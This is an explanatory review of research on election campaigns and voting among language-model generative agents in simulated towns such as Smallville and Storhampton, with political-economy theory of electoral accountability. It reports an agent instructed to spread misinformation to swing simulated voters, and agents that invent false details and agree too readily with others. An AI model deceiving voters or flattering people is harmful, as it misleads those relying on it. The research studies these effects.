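# Election campaigns and voting among generative agents in simulated towns

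## What is an election among generative agents, and how could one tell that it works?

A generative agent is a simulated character whose words and actions come from a language model, an AI system trained to continue text. Researchers put these characters in a shared setting, such as a small town that looks like an old video game or a village that depends on one lake, and let them talk, plan and react to each other. In some simulations, the characters hold elections. One of them runs for mayor, or the rules require a vote every few rounds and give the winner power over the others.

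Elections among generative agents are interesting for two different reasons. Simulated people might serve as cheap test subjects for theories about human society. Language models also increasingly work in groups, so it matters what happens when one of them gets authority and the others can vote it out.

The term "generative agent" comes from *Generative Agents* (2023), by Park, Morris and colleagues, who built a town called Smallville with twenty-five inhabitants. Each began with a persona, a written description of the character. In Smallville, this was one paragraph about the character's job and relationships. The program stored each phrase of that paragraph as a memory, then added whatever the agent perceived. Before each action, it scored the memories for recency, importance and relevance to the situation, and put the highest-scoring ones in the language model's prompt. From time to time,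 the model also drew general conclusions from recent memories and wrote plans, and the program saved both as memories.

Memory of this kind matters for elections because a voter can judge a candidate's record only if it is in the voter's prompt. In Smallville, a memory's recency score shrank by 0.5% for every hour of game time since the agent last used it. At that rate, the memory of a campaign promise, unused for a month, would keep less than 3% of its original recency score (before rescaling), and only its importance or relevance could get it into the prompt. Other designs avoid this problem by putting the whole history of the game into every prompt. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) use the word "harness" for all the code that surrounds the model and controls how it runs. An agent's behavior can come from the model, the harness or the persona,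 and it is often hard to tell which. Park and colleagues also warn that describing agents as doing things is shorthand and does not imply human-like agency. This caution also applies to words like "promise" and "vote".

A candidate agent seeks an office, and a voter agent chooses among the candidates. In small groups, every agent may be both. The incumbent is the agent that holds the office when an election takes place, and the incumbency rate is the share of elections that incumbents win. Under plurality voting, a common rule, the candidate with the most votes wins, even with less than half of them. With five voters, two votes are enough if the other three pick three different candidates.

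An election among generative agents differs from a simulation that uses artificial voters to forecast a real election. *ElectionSim* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) built a pool of about a million simulated voters from Twitter posts and got the 2020 US presidential result right in 47 of 51 states (counting Washington, D.C.). Such a forecast can be checked against the real result, but when agents elect one of their own there is no outside result, so we need another way to define what it means for the election to work.

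### Four grades of election

These elections differ a great deal in how much hangs on them, and it helps to sort them into four grades.

At the lowest level, agents only talk about a candidacy. One agent announces that it is running, the others gossip about it, and nothing more happens, as with the would-be mayor of Smallville. This can show that news spreads and that agents form opinions about each other, but it can't show anything about government because no agent governs.

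The next step is a campaign with opinion polls, in which candidate agents make speeches or post messages and the experimenters repeatedly ask voter agents whom they would choose. The experimenters can then measure persuasion by seeing whether answers change after a speech. But the candidates can promise anything, because no one will hold them to it.

In a single vote with consequences, the winner gets real power inside the simulation, such as control of a budget, a say over the rules or the right to punish. Researchers can then compare the winner's actions with its campaign statements. But there is no later election that could influence how the winner acts.

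The highest grade is a series of votes in which the incumbent can lose the office. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents elected a manager by plurality vote every five rounds, and the incumbent could stand again. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) also has leaders face repeated elections.

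Only repeated votes can test accountability, because voters need a record to judge and the office-holder needs something to lose. If the winner of a one-off vote governs well, the reason may be that its persona describes a generous person, or that the underlying model tends to cooperate whatever its role. The prospect of being voted out can't be the reason, because there is no later vote.

### How elections are supposed to restrain office-holders

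Political scientists distinguish two ways of deciding how to vote. Prospective voters choose based on what the candidates say they will do, while retrospective voters choose based on how the incumbent has performed.

Prospective voting is weak because nothing binds winners to their platforms. Ferejohn (1986) made this problem the starting point of his theory in *Incumbent performance and electoral control*. If all politicians want the same things and can do whatever suits them once in office, a sensible voter will ignore their promises. Ferejohn's voters therefore keep the incumbent if the past term went well enough and otherwise elect someone else. This requires a challenger, but the challenger doesn't need a program.

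The re-election threshold is how well an office-holder must perform to be re-elected. The basic reasoning goes back to *The Control of Politicians* (Barro, 1973). An office-holder can abuse the office now and lose it, or behave well and keep it. They have reason to behave well only if the gain from abuse now is no greater than the value of staying in office, discounted because it comes later.

Acemoglu (2017), in *Introduction to Political Economy*, a set of MIT lecture slides, gives the simplest version. Let y be the resources that the office-holder controls each term, R the worth of the office itself (a salary, say), and g the amount that voters require the office-holder to spend on the public. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight that the office-holder gives to a payoff next term compared with the same payoff now. Someone who behaves keeps R + y − g every term. Someone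 who grabs everything gets R + y once and then nothing. So the extra gain from abuse is g, and the office-holder will behave if

g ≤ δ(R + y − g) / (1 − δ), which simplifies to g ≤ δ(R + y).

If the budget is 100, the salary is 20 and the discount factor is 0.8, the most that voters can require is 0.8 × 120 = 96. An office-holder who complies keeps 24 a term, and an endless series of such terms is worth 24 / 0.2 = 120 today, the same as taking the whole budget and the salary once. If voters require 99, the office-holder keeps only 21 a term, which is worth 105, so taking the 120 and leaving office is better. If the office-holder is less patient, with a discount factor of 0.5, voters can require no more than 60.

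Perhaps surprisingly, a more valuable office therefore gives voters more control, because the office-holder has more to lose. Only the office's advantage over the alternative counts, so Barro subtracts what the politician could earn elsewhere. In a simulation, the alternative is usually going back to being an ordinary member of the group. Ferejohn showed that the threat of removal weakens when defeated office-holders have a good chance of returning, as seems quite likely in a group of five.

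The theory also requires that politicians expect to face future elections. In Barro's model, politicians take as much as they can in a final term because they won't face voters again. Barro thought voters could still control politicians in earlier terms, with the final term as a sort of reward for good behavior. Ferejohn disagreed. He argued that voters would refuse to re-elect anyone about to enter a final term. Politicians would foresee this, so voters would lose control of the term before it as well, and then of each earlier term. Simulations end too, so it matters whether the agents know when.

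Real voters rarely see what the office-holder did. In Ferejohn's model, voters see only the result, which is effort multiplied by luck. If luck is bad enough, reaching the threshold for re-election takes more effort than the office is worth, and the incumbent stops trying. If the threshold is too low, the incumbent can reach it with little effort. A worse problem arises when each voter looks only at their own share, because the incumbent needs to satisfy only a bare majority and can play voters off against each other. Any voter left out would do better by asking for less, so voters keep lowering their demands until they all get nothing. Ferejohn's remedy is for voters to judge the incumbent by how the whole group has done.

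A more basic objection is that if all politicians are alike, voters have little reason to carry out the threat, since the replacement will be no better. Acemoglu points out that even a small drawback to changing office-holders can make the arrangement collapse. One answer is to assume that politicians differ. In *Replacement and Reputation* (2025), for example, some are intrinsically motivated to work for the public, so a bad record gives voters reason to expect bad work in future. This assumption probably fits generative agents better, since their personas and underlying models often differ. It also means that an election can help a group either by picking a better office-holder or by discipline, which means making the same office-holder behave better.

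### Three tests

The theory suggests three things to check in any simulated election.

One test is whether candidates make specific promises and later keep them. Seyedin and colleagues could compare a promise like "I will put in 15 tokens" with what the agent then paid, but no conduct would clearly break a promise like "I will listen to everyone." The winner must also have had the power to do what it promised.

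For comparison with human politicians, Pétry and Collette (2009), in *Measuring How Political Parties Keep Their Promises*, reviewed 18 articles and chapters from forty years of research on North America and Europe and found that parties fulfilled 67% of their promises on average. That is higher than most people would guess, but the figure is rough because the rate varied widely between countries and periods, and they found serious weaknesses of method in most of the studies. Royed, Thomson and colleagues (2017) later reached a similar result using common definitions. They examined over 20,000 pledges from 57 campaigns in 12 countries and found that many governing parties were highly likely to keep theirs.

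The share of pledges a government has kept depends on how one counts them. According to PoliticsHome, Theresa May's British government delivered 69% of its manifesto if every pledge counts equally, but 48% if pledges are weighted by how important the public considered them. Voters also may not notice when pledges are kept. The Bertelsmann Stiftung (2018) found that a German coalition had fully or partly kept almost 80% of its 188 commitments, but only 13% of eligible voters believed it had kept all or a large part of them.

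The 67% figure is not a suitable benchmark for agents, because their promises can be easier to keep. A party needs money, time and often a coalition partner to keep its word, while an agent that has promised 15 tokens needs only to write the number 15. Keeping 90% of such promises therefore doesn't show that agents are more honest than human politicians.

Another test is whether votes change when performance changes. The rate at which incumbents win can be a very misleading measure of this. In Acemoglu's simple model, the threat of removal works perfectly, so every incumbent behaves well and is re-elected. A rising re-election rate can also be consistent with voter control. In *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, a comment on Ferejohn's article, Gieczewski and Li (2023) found a mistake in his claim that voters should keep the threshold for re-election constant. Voters do better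 by becoming more lenient over time, because incumbents work harder early on if they expect re-election to become easier. In one example, the incumbent's chance of re-election starts at 50% and climbs towards about 68%.

To tell whether voters hold an incumbent to account, one needs to compare good and bad records with everything else as equal as possible. Human politics occasionally allows this. Acemoglu describes a study by Ferraz and Finan of Brazilian mayors whom the authorities had picked at random for audits. Some voters learned of a mayor's corruption just before an election and others only after it. The early news hurt corrupt mayors at the polls, more so where there were more local radio stations to spread it. The comparison is much easier in a simulated town, where experimenters can rerun the same election with the same agents and a worse record, and see whether the votes change.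 If the incumbent wins either way, the voters are not holding it to account, however sensible their stated reasons sound.

The last test is whether the office-holder gains while the group loses. This requires measuring both the office-holder's payoff and social welfare, which is the study's measure of how well the whole group does. Many experiments measure social welfare with one of two standard games. In a public goods game, each player decides how much to give to a pool that is multiplied and shared equally, so giving helps the group but leaves the giver with less. In a common-pool resource game, anyone can take from a shared stock, such as the fish in a lake, which collapses if the group takes too much.

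An office-holder's extra income is worrying when it comes out of what the others would have had under a different leader or with no leader, and showing that takes a comparison group. If the office-holder and the group both do badly, the likely explanation is incompetence or bad luck, and there is little reason to object to the office-holder's gain when both do well. Even well-behaved incumbents in the numerical example keep 24 a term, and voters cannot push that lower without losing control. A salary that the experimenters wrote into the rules is not evidence of greed either.

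## What happened when an agent ran for mayor of Smallville?

Park and colleagues gave Sam Moore, one of Smallville's twenty-five agents, the intention to run for mayor, then ran the town for two days of game time to see which agents would find out. They report no vote, so nobody won or took office, and there was no way to see whether Sam would have kept a promise. No agent decided on its own to run against him, and his only rival ran because a user told him to. Smallville therefore belongs to the lowest of the four grades of election.

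Smallville's figures on how news spreads are the most cited in the field, according to *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026). The Smallville study also shows in unusual detail what an agent remembers about a candidate, and any later vote among such agents depends on those memories.

The agents ran on gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, because access to the stronger GPT-4 was still by invitation only. Even with the weaker model, simulating two game days took several real days and cost thousands of dollars. This may be why the simulation ended before any election day, and why the figures on the candidacy come from a single run.

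### How an agent remembers that someone is running

Each agent has a memory stream, a list of its experiences written as English sentences. Each entry also includes the times it was created and last retrieved. After Sam tells his neighbor Tom Moreno about his candidacy, Tom's stream might contain "Sam Moore told Tom that he is running for mayor."

The program selects memories by recency, importance and relevance because the full list was too long for the model's prompt. Park and colleagues also thought the full list would distract the model.

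A memory's recency score falls by 0.5% an hour, so after h hours without retrieval it is 0.995^h. Each retrieval resets the score to 1, so news that keeps coming up in conversation keeps a high score.

The language model rates each memory's importance once, when the memory is new, as a whole number from 1 to 10. The prompt gives brushing teeth as an example of a 1 and a break-up as an example of a 10. The model gave 2 to cleaning a room and 8 to asking a crush out. The prompt's scale measures how "poignant" a memory is, which is odd for politics because a mayor's bad budget could matter a great deal to a voter without being poignant.

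Relevance measures how closely the memory matches the current situation. The program uses the language model to turn the memory and the current question or event into embeddings, long lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is higher when the meanings are closer.

The program then rescales each of the three scores so that the lowest in the stream becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, and adds them up:

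score = α₁ × recency + α₂ × importance + α₃ × relevance

The α's are weights, and Park and colleagues set all of them to 1. The memories with the highest totals go into the prompt until it is full.

Suppose Tom heard Sam's news at the end of the first day, and Isabella Rodriguez, who runs the café, asks him about Sam 24 hours later. The memory's raw recency score is 0.995^24, or about 0.887. Rescaling makes its age count for more. Tom's oldest unused memories are 48 hours old and score 0.786, and his newest scores 1, so the news gets a rescaled score of (0.887 − 0.786) / (1 − 0.786), or about 0.47.

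The other two scores are invented for this example. If the model rated the news 6 for importance and Tom's memories range from 1 to 8, the importance score is 5/7, or 0.71. Isabella's question is about Sam, so relevance might be 0.9. Adding recency brings the total to 2.08. A memory of stocking a shelf ten minutes ago gets about 1 for recency but perhaps 0.14 for importance and 0.1 for relevance, a total of 1.24. The candidacy scores higher, so Tom will probably remember it.

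Now suppose Isabella asks about Valentine's Day instead. The relevance of the candidacy drops to perhaps 0.1 and its total score to 1.28, barely above the shelf's score and well below that of anything recent about Valentine's Day. So an agent can easily remember day-old news when somebody asks about it, but may never bring it up otherwise. When an agent starts a conversation, the program searches that agent's memory only for its relationship with the other agent and for what the other agent is doing.

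Agents also need a way to turn scattered impressions of a candidate into a settled opinion. Reflection, the step in which the model draws general conclusions from recent memories, could do this. Once the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day, the model reads the agent's 100 latest memories and proposes three questions that those memories could answer. The program then retrieves memories for each question, and the model bases its conclusions on them. No part of this procedure is specific to candidates, so an agent forms a considered view of Sam only if the model happens to pick him as one of the most notable topics of the last few hours.

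### How far the news traveled

At the start, only Sam knew about his candidacy. At the end of the second day, Park and colleagues asked every agent, "Do you know who is running for mayor?" They counted an answer as a yes if it showed knowledge of the candidacy, so Klaus Mueller's answer that Sam had expressed interest in running was a yes, while Tamara Taylor's answer that she wasn't sure who was running was a no. They then checked the memory stream of each agent counted as a yes and found the conversation in which it had learned the news.

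The number of agents who knew Sam was running for mayor rose from one (4% of the town) to eight (32%), including Sam. The researchers also tracked news of Isabella's plan for a Valentine's Day party at her café, which spread from one agent to thirteen, including Isabella.

The check on the yes answers rules out lucky guesses, but it doesn't catch agents that had heard the news and failed to report it. At least one agent, the painter Rajiv Patel, had heard about Sam's candidacy but told an interviewer who asked about the local election that he hadn't been following it closely. By the rule above, his answer would count as a no. Eight is therefore best read as the number of agents who could report the news when asked, and more may have heard it.

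The interview method may be partly at fault. In *Infected Smallville*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) reran the town to study how agents react to news of an epidemic. They found that the original interview method often left out critical information because it retrieved a limited set of memories and gave the model only a summary of them. When they instead gave the model up to 1,000 memories in full, the answers became much more accurate. The same problem could affect an election, since a ballot is also a question put to an agent, and an agent whose prompt leaves out a candidate would have to vote as if it had never heard of him.

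News of Isabella's party may have spread further than news of Sam's candidacy because she had to invite people for her plan to work, and she spent her days behind the counter of a café where they came to her. Sam had no rally to invite people to and no election day to prepare for. A difference in acquaintances is a less likely reason, since Sam knows ten other agents and Isabella knows nine in the list of starting relationships that Choi and colleagues give for their rerun. With only one run and two pieces of news to compare, this explanation is a guess.

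The number of agents who hear about the party seems to be stable. Choi and colleagues ran the town three times without the epidemic, using the newer GPT-4.1-mini, and found that 13, 12 and 13 agents knew about the party shortly before it began. They didn't measure how many knew about Sam's candidacy, so we can't tell from their runs whether eight is typical. They also changed how agents decide whether to start a conversation, because the model's original yes-or-no decision was too sensitive to small changes in the prompt. Agents spread news by talking, so the wording of the original prompt probably affected how many heard about Sam.

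How far news spreads also depends on who knows whom. In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, researchers asked a DeepSeek language model whether agents would pass on the party invitation, fitted a simple probability rule to its answers, and simulated the spread on different networks of acquaintances. The invitation reached about 7 of the 25 agents when each knew four others, about 19 when each knew ten, and all 25 when every informed agent could talk to everyone. The researchers modeled only the party, but the same should hold for a candidacy. Designers therefore largely determine how well informed voters are by choosing which agents know each other.

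But a lack of contact can't fully explain Sam's modest result. Park and colleagues also measured how many pairs of agents knew of each other, and the share rose over the two days from 16.7% to 74%, or from about 50 of the 300 possible pairs to about 222. Yet by the end, two thirds of the town still could not name the only candidate. The agents were evidently meeting and talking, but mostly about other things, as one would expect from a memory search that doesn't bring up the election by itself.

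Agents also didn't always act on what they knew. Of the twelve agents who heard about the party from others, five came. Three of the seven who stayed away said they had something else to do. The other four had expressed interest when asked, but on the day they made no plan to go. If Smallville had held an election, an agent would have had to hear of it, remember it and plan to go at the right time. Attendance at the party suggests that many would have failed at one of these steps. Opinion polls among agents may also mislead, since agents don't always act on their stated intentions.

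### What the agents said about Sam

Sam told Tom at the grocery store that he was running for mayor. When Tom asked why, Sam said that he had been involved in local politics for years, felt that he could make a difference and wanted to bring new ideas. He did not name any of these ideas or commit to doing anything, so if he had won, no one could have judged whether he kept his word.

Tom called Sam's candidacy great news. Later that day, he discussed Sam's chances with John Lin, a coworker at the pharmacy who had heard about the candidacy from someone else. Tom thought Sam had a good chance because he had been working hard in the community. Yet Tom told Isabella that he didn't like Sam and found him "out of touch with the community".

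Human voters also tell different people different things, and Tom might be polite to John, who thinks well of Sam, and frank with Isabella. But there are simpler explanations. The program may have retrieved different memories for the two conversations, or the model may have just continued each one in a plausible way, since the same prompt can produce different answers. Park and colleagues present the conversations as examples of what agents can do and don't test which explanation is right. The answer matters a lot for an election, because if Tom has no stable opinion of Sam, his vote depends on which memories happen to score highest when he gets the ballot.

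A user posing as a news reporter asked John who was running, and John replied that he, Tom and their neighbor Yuriko Yamamoto had all agreed to vote for Sam because they liked his platform. This is hard to reconcile with what Tom told Isabella. It's also unclear what platform John meant, given how little Sam offered Tom. The three may have agreed in a real conversation, or John may have embellished, but Park and colleagues don't show such a conversation.

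John's persona also partly explains his support for Sam. The researchers wrote in John's description that he thought Sam was a kind and nice man, and that he and Tom enjoyed discussing local politics. They therefore supplied the candidate, a voter who liked him, and two colleagues who were inclined to talk about elections. The conversations that followed were new, but it is unsurprising that John and Tom discussed the election.

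Smallville had a second candidate, John, for a while. Users can address an agent as its "inner voice", which makes the model more likely to treat the message as an order. One user told John this way that he was going to run against Sam. John decided to run and told his wife and son. Nothing suggests that he had any ambition of his own or any quarrel with Sam. The example shows that an agent will run for office on command, even against someone its persona describes as kind and nice. That is useful for experimenters who want a contested election, but it doesn't show whether agents seek power when nobody tells them to.

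### Errors that would matter in a vote

Rajiv failed to recall something, whereas Isabella added a false detail. Asked about the election, she correctly said that Sam was running, but she also said he would make an announcement the next day, which the two had never discussed. Park and colleagues found that agents rarely invented whole experiences and more often added false details to true ones. Among voters, this may be more dangerous than not knowing about Sam, which a voter can at least admit. A voter who expects an announcement that Sam never planned might later hold its absence against him.

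Some of the false details came from the model's general knowledge. Yuriko described her neighbor Adam Smith as the author of *The Wealth of Nations*, because he shares his name with the eighteenth-century economist. A candidate with a famous name could presumably inherit a reputation in the same way. Park and colleagues also warn that a carefully worded conversation might persuade an agent that something happened when it didn't. They didn't test this, but an incumbent could use such conversations to mislead voters.

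The other problem was that the agents agreed too readily. Other characters suggested additions to Isabella's Valentine's party, including a Shakespeare reading and a professional networking event. These didn't fit her interests, but she rarely refused, and in time she began to describe herself as very interested in literature. Park and colleagues suspected instruction tuning, the extra training that makes a language model follow requests and answer helpfully, but they did not test this by running the town with a model that lacked it. Nearly all experiments of this kind have the same problem. It is a reason to discount the friendly reception of Sam's candidacy, because agents who agree this readily would probably also encourage a neighbor who is running for mayor.

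None of these errors counted heavily against the study's goal, which was believable behavior. Park and colleagues had 100 people rank the answers that agents gave in interviews, where "Who is running for mayor?" was one of the possible questions. They ranked the full design as more believable than versions without some or all of the memory functions, and more believable than crowdworkers playing the same characters in writing. But Tom is believable both when he praises Sam and when he criticizes him. An election needs voters whose opinions follow from what they know, and a believability ranking can't show whether they do. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, describes the team's later work as a move from believability to accuracy, for much the same reason.

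### How the candidacy became a "mayoral race"

Journalists made the election sound bigger than it was. Tangermann, in *Researchers Let 25 AI Bots Loose Inside a Virtual Town*, described "a Smallville mayoral race" with small-town drama, and quoted Tom's attack on Sam but not his praise. The article's subtitle described a game of *The Sims* "without any human intervention". InsideHook retold the same exchange as small-town gossip. Document Journal (2023) wrote that the agents acted "without the need for outside prompts" and that Sam's plan was soon widely discussed in town.

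The researchers had encouraged some of this. "The talk of the town" is their own phrase, and it overstates how far the news spread, since only eight of the twenty-five agents could report it. They also wrote that the news spread without any user intervention. That is accurate, but a reader could easily take it to cover the decision to run, which came from the researchers. Joon Sung Park's remark, in Stanford HAI's *Computational Agents Exhibit Believable Humanlike Behavior* (2023), that the team designed nothing "at a societal level" could mislead in the same way. The researchers wrote no code to make the agents gossip about Sam, but the personas they wrote included a candidate and several reasons to discuss him. The description in *Agentic Large Language Models*, largely unscripted "but not fully", is more accurate.

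Park and colleagues reported that some agents supported Sam and others were undecided, but they did not count his supporters. They asked every agent whether it knew who was running, and the number who knew rose from one to eight. That could have happened whether Sam won over everyone who heard of him or no one. It therefore does not show that Sam's campaign slowly gained support, as al Attar wrote in a student publication at the American University of Beirut. Measuring his support over time would have required asking the agents repeatedly how they meant to vote, as experimenters did in later simulated towns.

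## How do candidate agents campaign, and what moves the voters?

After Smallville, researchers built simulated towns around an election. Two candidates with opposed views compete, the voters know an election is under way, and in some towns the experimenters poll them repeatedly. No winner takes office, but these campaigns can show whether candidates stick to their views and what changes voters' minds.

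### Riverbend and its game master

Riverbend, a fictional town on the day it elects a mayor, is one of the examples that come with Concordia, a Google DeepMind software library for simulations with generative agents. *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (2023) introduced the library. Concordia borrows its structure from tabletop role-playing games, in which players say what their characters try to do and a game master decides what happens. In Concordia, a language model plays the game master as well as the characters. An agent describes in plain English what it wants to do, and the game master interprets the description, works out the result from the current state of the town, and tells the agents what happened.

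If a voter writes that she walks to the town hall and votes, but the polls closed an hour ago, the game master has to notice and tell her that she is too late. An election in Concordia can therefore depend on the game master's rulings as well as the voters' choices, and a candidate could lose a vote because of a mistaken ruling.

*Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (2025) describes a later design of Concordia that builds players and the game master from the same kinds of components and lets an "entity" represent a whole organization, such as a court or a government agency. In principle, a Concordia town could have a town hall for its mayor to run, though Riverbend covers only election day.

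Platnick, Bengueddache and colleagues (2025) used Riverbend in *ID-RAG* to test whether candidates stay true to their stated identity. Their version had five agents: a conservative candidate named Alice, a progressive candidate named Bob, two ordinary voters, and Charlie, who was assigned to spread disinformation about Alice. It ran for seven one-hour steps, with the polls open from 11:00 to 15:00. The electorate was small, and the researchers measured how the candidates behaved, not how anyone voted.

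The researchers were worried about identity drift. In the standard design, the model infers who the agent is from the agent's memories at every step. As the campaign goes on, new conversations crowd out the memories that define the candidate, who may become too easily influenced by others. To prevent this, they stored the candidate's identity separately, as 15 or 16 linked facts such as "Alice is politically Conservative." Before each action, the model selects the kinds of facts relevant to the situation, and the program looks them up and adds them to the prompt. The researchers compared this design with the standard one and with a version that always put the full list in the prompt. They ran each version four times on each of three models.

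At every step, the candidates took a 20-question quiz about themselves, with questions such as what their profession was and how they viewed technology in cities. The score is the average similarity in meaning between their answers and the correct ones, not the share of correct answers. With GPT-4o mini, Alice's score at the last step was 0.51 under the standard design and 0.58 with the looked-up facts, while Bob's was 0.52 and 0.60. The gains were modest, and the test favored the new design because its agents could consult their list of facts during the quiz.

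GPT-4.1 also rated, from 1 to 10, how well each action by a candidate fitted that candidate's identity. Agents running on Qwen2.5-7B, the smallest model, scored about 9 in every version, even though they were stuck in repetitive conversations. A candidate who does the same few things all day is easy to rate as consistent, so a high score does not by itself show that a candidate is campaigning well.

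Bob generally scored lower than Alice. Platnick and colleagues attribute this partly to his preference for modernization over environmental protection in an election that was largely about the environment. Bob's persona is also unusual, because he is called progressive but opposes rules that slow growth, while the conservative Alice wants to protect the environment. Language models' training data presumably contains far more examples of the opposite combination, and this may have pulled Bob away from his assigned views, but the experiment didn't test that.

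### One day in Storhampton

A year earlier, Puelma Touzel, Sarangi and colleagues (2024) focused on the voters in *A Simulation System Towards Solving Societal-Scale Manipulation*. They wanted to test defenses against online manipulation in a simulation, because manipulating a real electorate for an experiment would be unethical. They connected Concordia to a working server for Mastodon, an open-source social network similar to Twitter. To save time and money, they did not simulate offline life, so the agents interacted only by posting, replying, liking and following.

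The setting is Storhampton, a fictional town of about 2,500 people with declining factory jobs, a poverty rate of 15% and some tension between long-time residents and immigrants. The simulation had 20 or 100 agents, including two candidates for mayor. Bill campaigned on "providing tax breaks to local industry and creating jobs to help grow the economy", and Bradley on "increasing regulation to protect the environment and expanding social programs". The program put both platforms into every agent's memory, and every agent followed both candidates on Mastodon, so, unlike in Smallville, an agent could hardly be unaware of the candidates.

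The prompts also gave the agents their motives. The candidates' goal was "to win the election and become the mayor of Storhampton". The ordinary agents' goal, which the researchers took from Riverbend, was to "have a good day and vote in the election". Storhampton is therefore not evidence that agents are ambitious or that they care about voting. The description of the town also called the race "a heated affair" and mentioned critics who attacked the conservative as out of touch and the progressive as a radical, so angry posts along these lines would not be surprising.

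To campaign, a candidate agent retrieved memories of how people saw it and its opponent, and the model used these and the candidate's persona to write a plan for improving the candidate's public image. For a voter agent, the program retrieved memories about each candidate, and the model summarized them as a general opinion. A second prompt then had the model update this opinion based on recent events. This step is an improvement on Smallville, which had no equivalent, but it also nudges voters toward changing their minds.

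Each run covered 24 hours in steps of 30 minutes. At every step, the researchers asked each agent to name in one word the candidate it wanted to vote for, and to rate each candidate from 1 (strong dislike) to 10 (strong favorability). Agents opened the app at about five random times a day, and also had a 15% chance of opening it at each step, which adds about seven more times. A run with 20 agents using GPT-4o-mini took under two and a half hours and cost $10.

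In the control condition, the voters had random personality scores and no instructions about politics. Bradley began with a clear lead. Over the day, Bill overtook him in the ratings and Bradley's lead in the vote poll disappeared. Puelma Touzel and colleagues suggest that Bradley's early lead came from the left-leaning tendency that other researchers have found in language models, and that social interaction then overrode it. They may be right, but they had no condition in which the voters couldn't read each other's posts, so we can't separate the influence of other agents from the effect of repeatedly prompting voters to reconsider.

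The second condition gave every voter the belief that they "don't care about the environment, only about having a stable job". Bill led from the first poll and stayed ahead all day. This was the clearest effect in the study and the least surprising, since giving voters that belief is close to telling them whom to choose.

In the third condition, only one voter, Glenn, differed from the control. The researchers told him to promote Bill by "underhanded means such as spreading misinformation" and doubled his basic use of the app to ten times a day. In the town of 20, Bradley's lead had almost disappeared after five steps, or two and a half hours. In the town of 100, where Glenn was 1% of the population rather than 5%, the polls looked much like the control's. The researchers concluded that a larger population dilutes a single manipulator's influence, so the number of manipulators would have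 to grow with the town to have the same effect.

I would not put much weight on Glenn's success.

Bradley's lead also disappeared in the control, but later, so Glenn at most sped up a change that would have happened anyway. Each condition ran only once at each size, and in a town of 20, one agent changing its answer moves the poll by about five points. The difference between the two towns could be due to dilution, as the researchers think, or to chance. They could have tested this by running the small town 30 times, which would have cost $300 at $10 a run.

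The voters' personalities seem to have mattered much less than the sentence about jobs. In the main runs, these were random scores on the "Big Five" traits that psychologists use, such as extraversion. In a test with 20 agents, the researchers replaced these with scores for social values, drawn from a survey of Portuguese adults and matched by age and gender. They used both the biased voters and the manipulator, and got similar results.

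The same team later made the town more lifelike. *SandboxSocial* (Puelma Touzel, Sarangi and colleagues) bases its personas on the posts of real Reddit users and adds a newspaper, the *Storhampton Gazette*, which publishes real headlines that a language model has rewritten to favor one candidate. The newspaper would allow a cleaner test of manipulation than Glenn does, because experimenters can vary the slant of the news and keep everything else the same. The paper demonstrates the tool but doesn't report its effect on the vote.

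*On Capturing the Narrative* (2026) describes manipulation on a much larger scale, in a game with 4,000 voter agents and a four-week presidential campaign. The players run bots on the voters' social network, which also includes language-model agents playing two journalists, two columnists, both candidates and the outgoing president. Only the simulated citizens can vote, and only what they see in the simulation can change their views. The players choose the tactics, so the manipulation doesn't depend on how one model interprets an instruction to be underhanded.

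### How much campaigning there is

How active a manipulator's audience is depends heavily on the settings. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues, 2026) turned Storhampton into a reusable scenario called "Fake Election", which includes Bill, Bradley and three streams of news, one for each side and one neutral. EASE stands for environment, agents, simulation engine and evaluation, and is meant to let researchers change one of these while holding the others fixed.

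The researchers used the scenario to test whether agents do more when a recommendation algorithm picks the ten posts they see than when they see the latest ten from accounts they follow. They counted posts, replies, likes and reposts, not votes. At first they allowed each agent 12 actions per step, and agents took a little over 11 with either feed. That limit had hidden a difference between the feeds. When the researchers raised the limit to 20, agents took 15.6 actions with the chronological feed and 16.9 with an algorithm trained on Twitter data.

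But hardly anyone reacts 16 times to ten posts, so the researchers added instructions to behave realistically and, in the strongest version, also had the model reason before acting. Activity fell to about two actions per step, the algorithm's advantage vanished, and original posts dropped from 28% of all actions to 3%. These figures are for a small model, Qwen3.5-4B. A larger version, given strict instructions but no extra reasoning, still took 16.2 actions with the algorithm and 13.0 without it.

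The experimenter can therefore run the same election in a town where everyone posts constantly or in one where almost nobody does. This presumably also changes how many voters someone like Glenn can reach. Sarangi and colleagues ran each setting ten times, which makes their results more reliable than the Storhampton polls, but they present the results as a demonstration of their method, not as findings about real social media.

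### Which persuasion techniques the agents use

*ElecTwit* (Bao, 2026) examines what agents write when they try to win votes. Its simulated platform imitates X (formerly Twitter), with a 280-character limit per message. Two candidates and 16 voters interact in nine hourly rounds a day. Voters can vote or abstain at the end of each day, and a final vote follows. Everyone sees the same feed and there are no direct messages, so candidates can't make private deals for votes. The agents keep diaries, condense them every evening, and see the condensed versions on the following days.

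Each agent had a score from −100 to 100 on six political topics, such as economic policy and immigration, and on five personality traits. Bao made sure the two candidates' scores were nearly opposite, since similar candidates would have had little to argue about. A separate agent invented news, including a scandal about the leading candidate on days 4 and 8.

In 11 simulations, the agents wrote 43,037 posts and comments. Bao had another language model label each message with any of 25 persuasion techniques it used. The prompts had not encouraged the agents to use these techniques, but the labeling model found 125,254 instances, or almost three per message. Appeals to credibility were the most common, at 14% of the total. The rest of the top five were appeals to logic, appeals to emotion, vagueness and distraction. Candidates relied especially on credibility, vagueness and distraction. Agents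 rarely used humor or made fun of themselves.

Three techniques in a message of 280 characters is a lot, and the labeling model may have counted too many. Some vagueness is also hard to avoid at that length. The larger problem is that the counts measure what agents tried, not what worked, because Bao didn't trace changes in votes to particular messages. Bao also doesn't report how many votes changed after each scandal.

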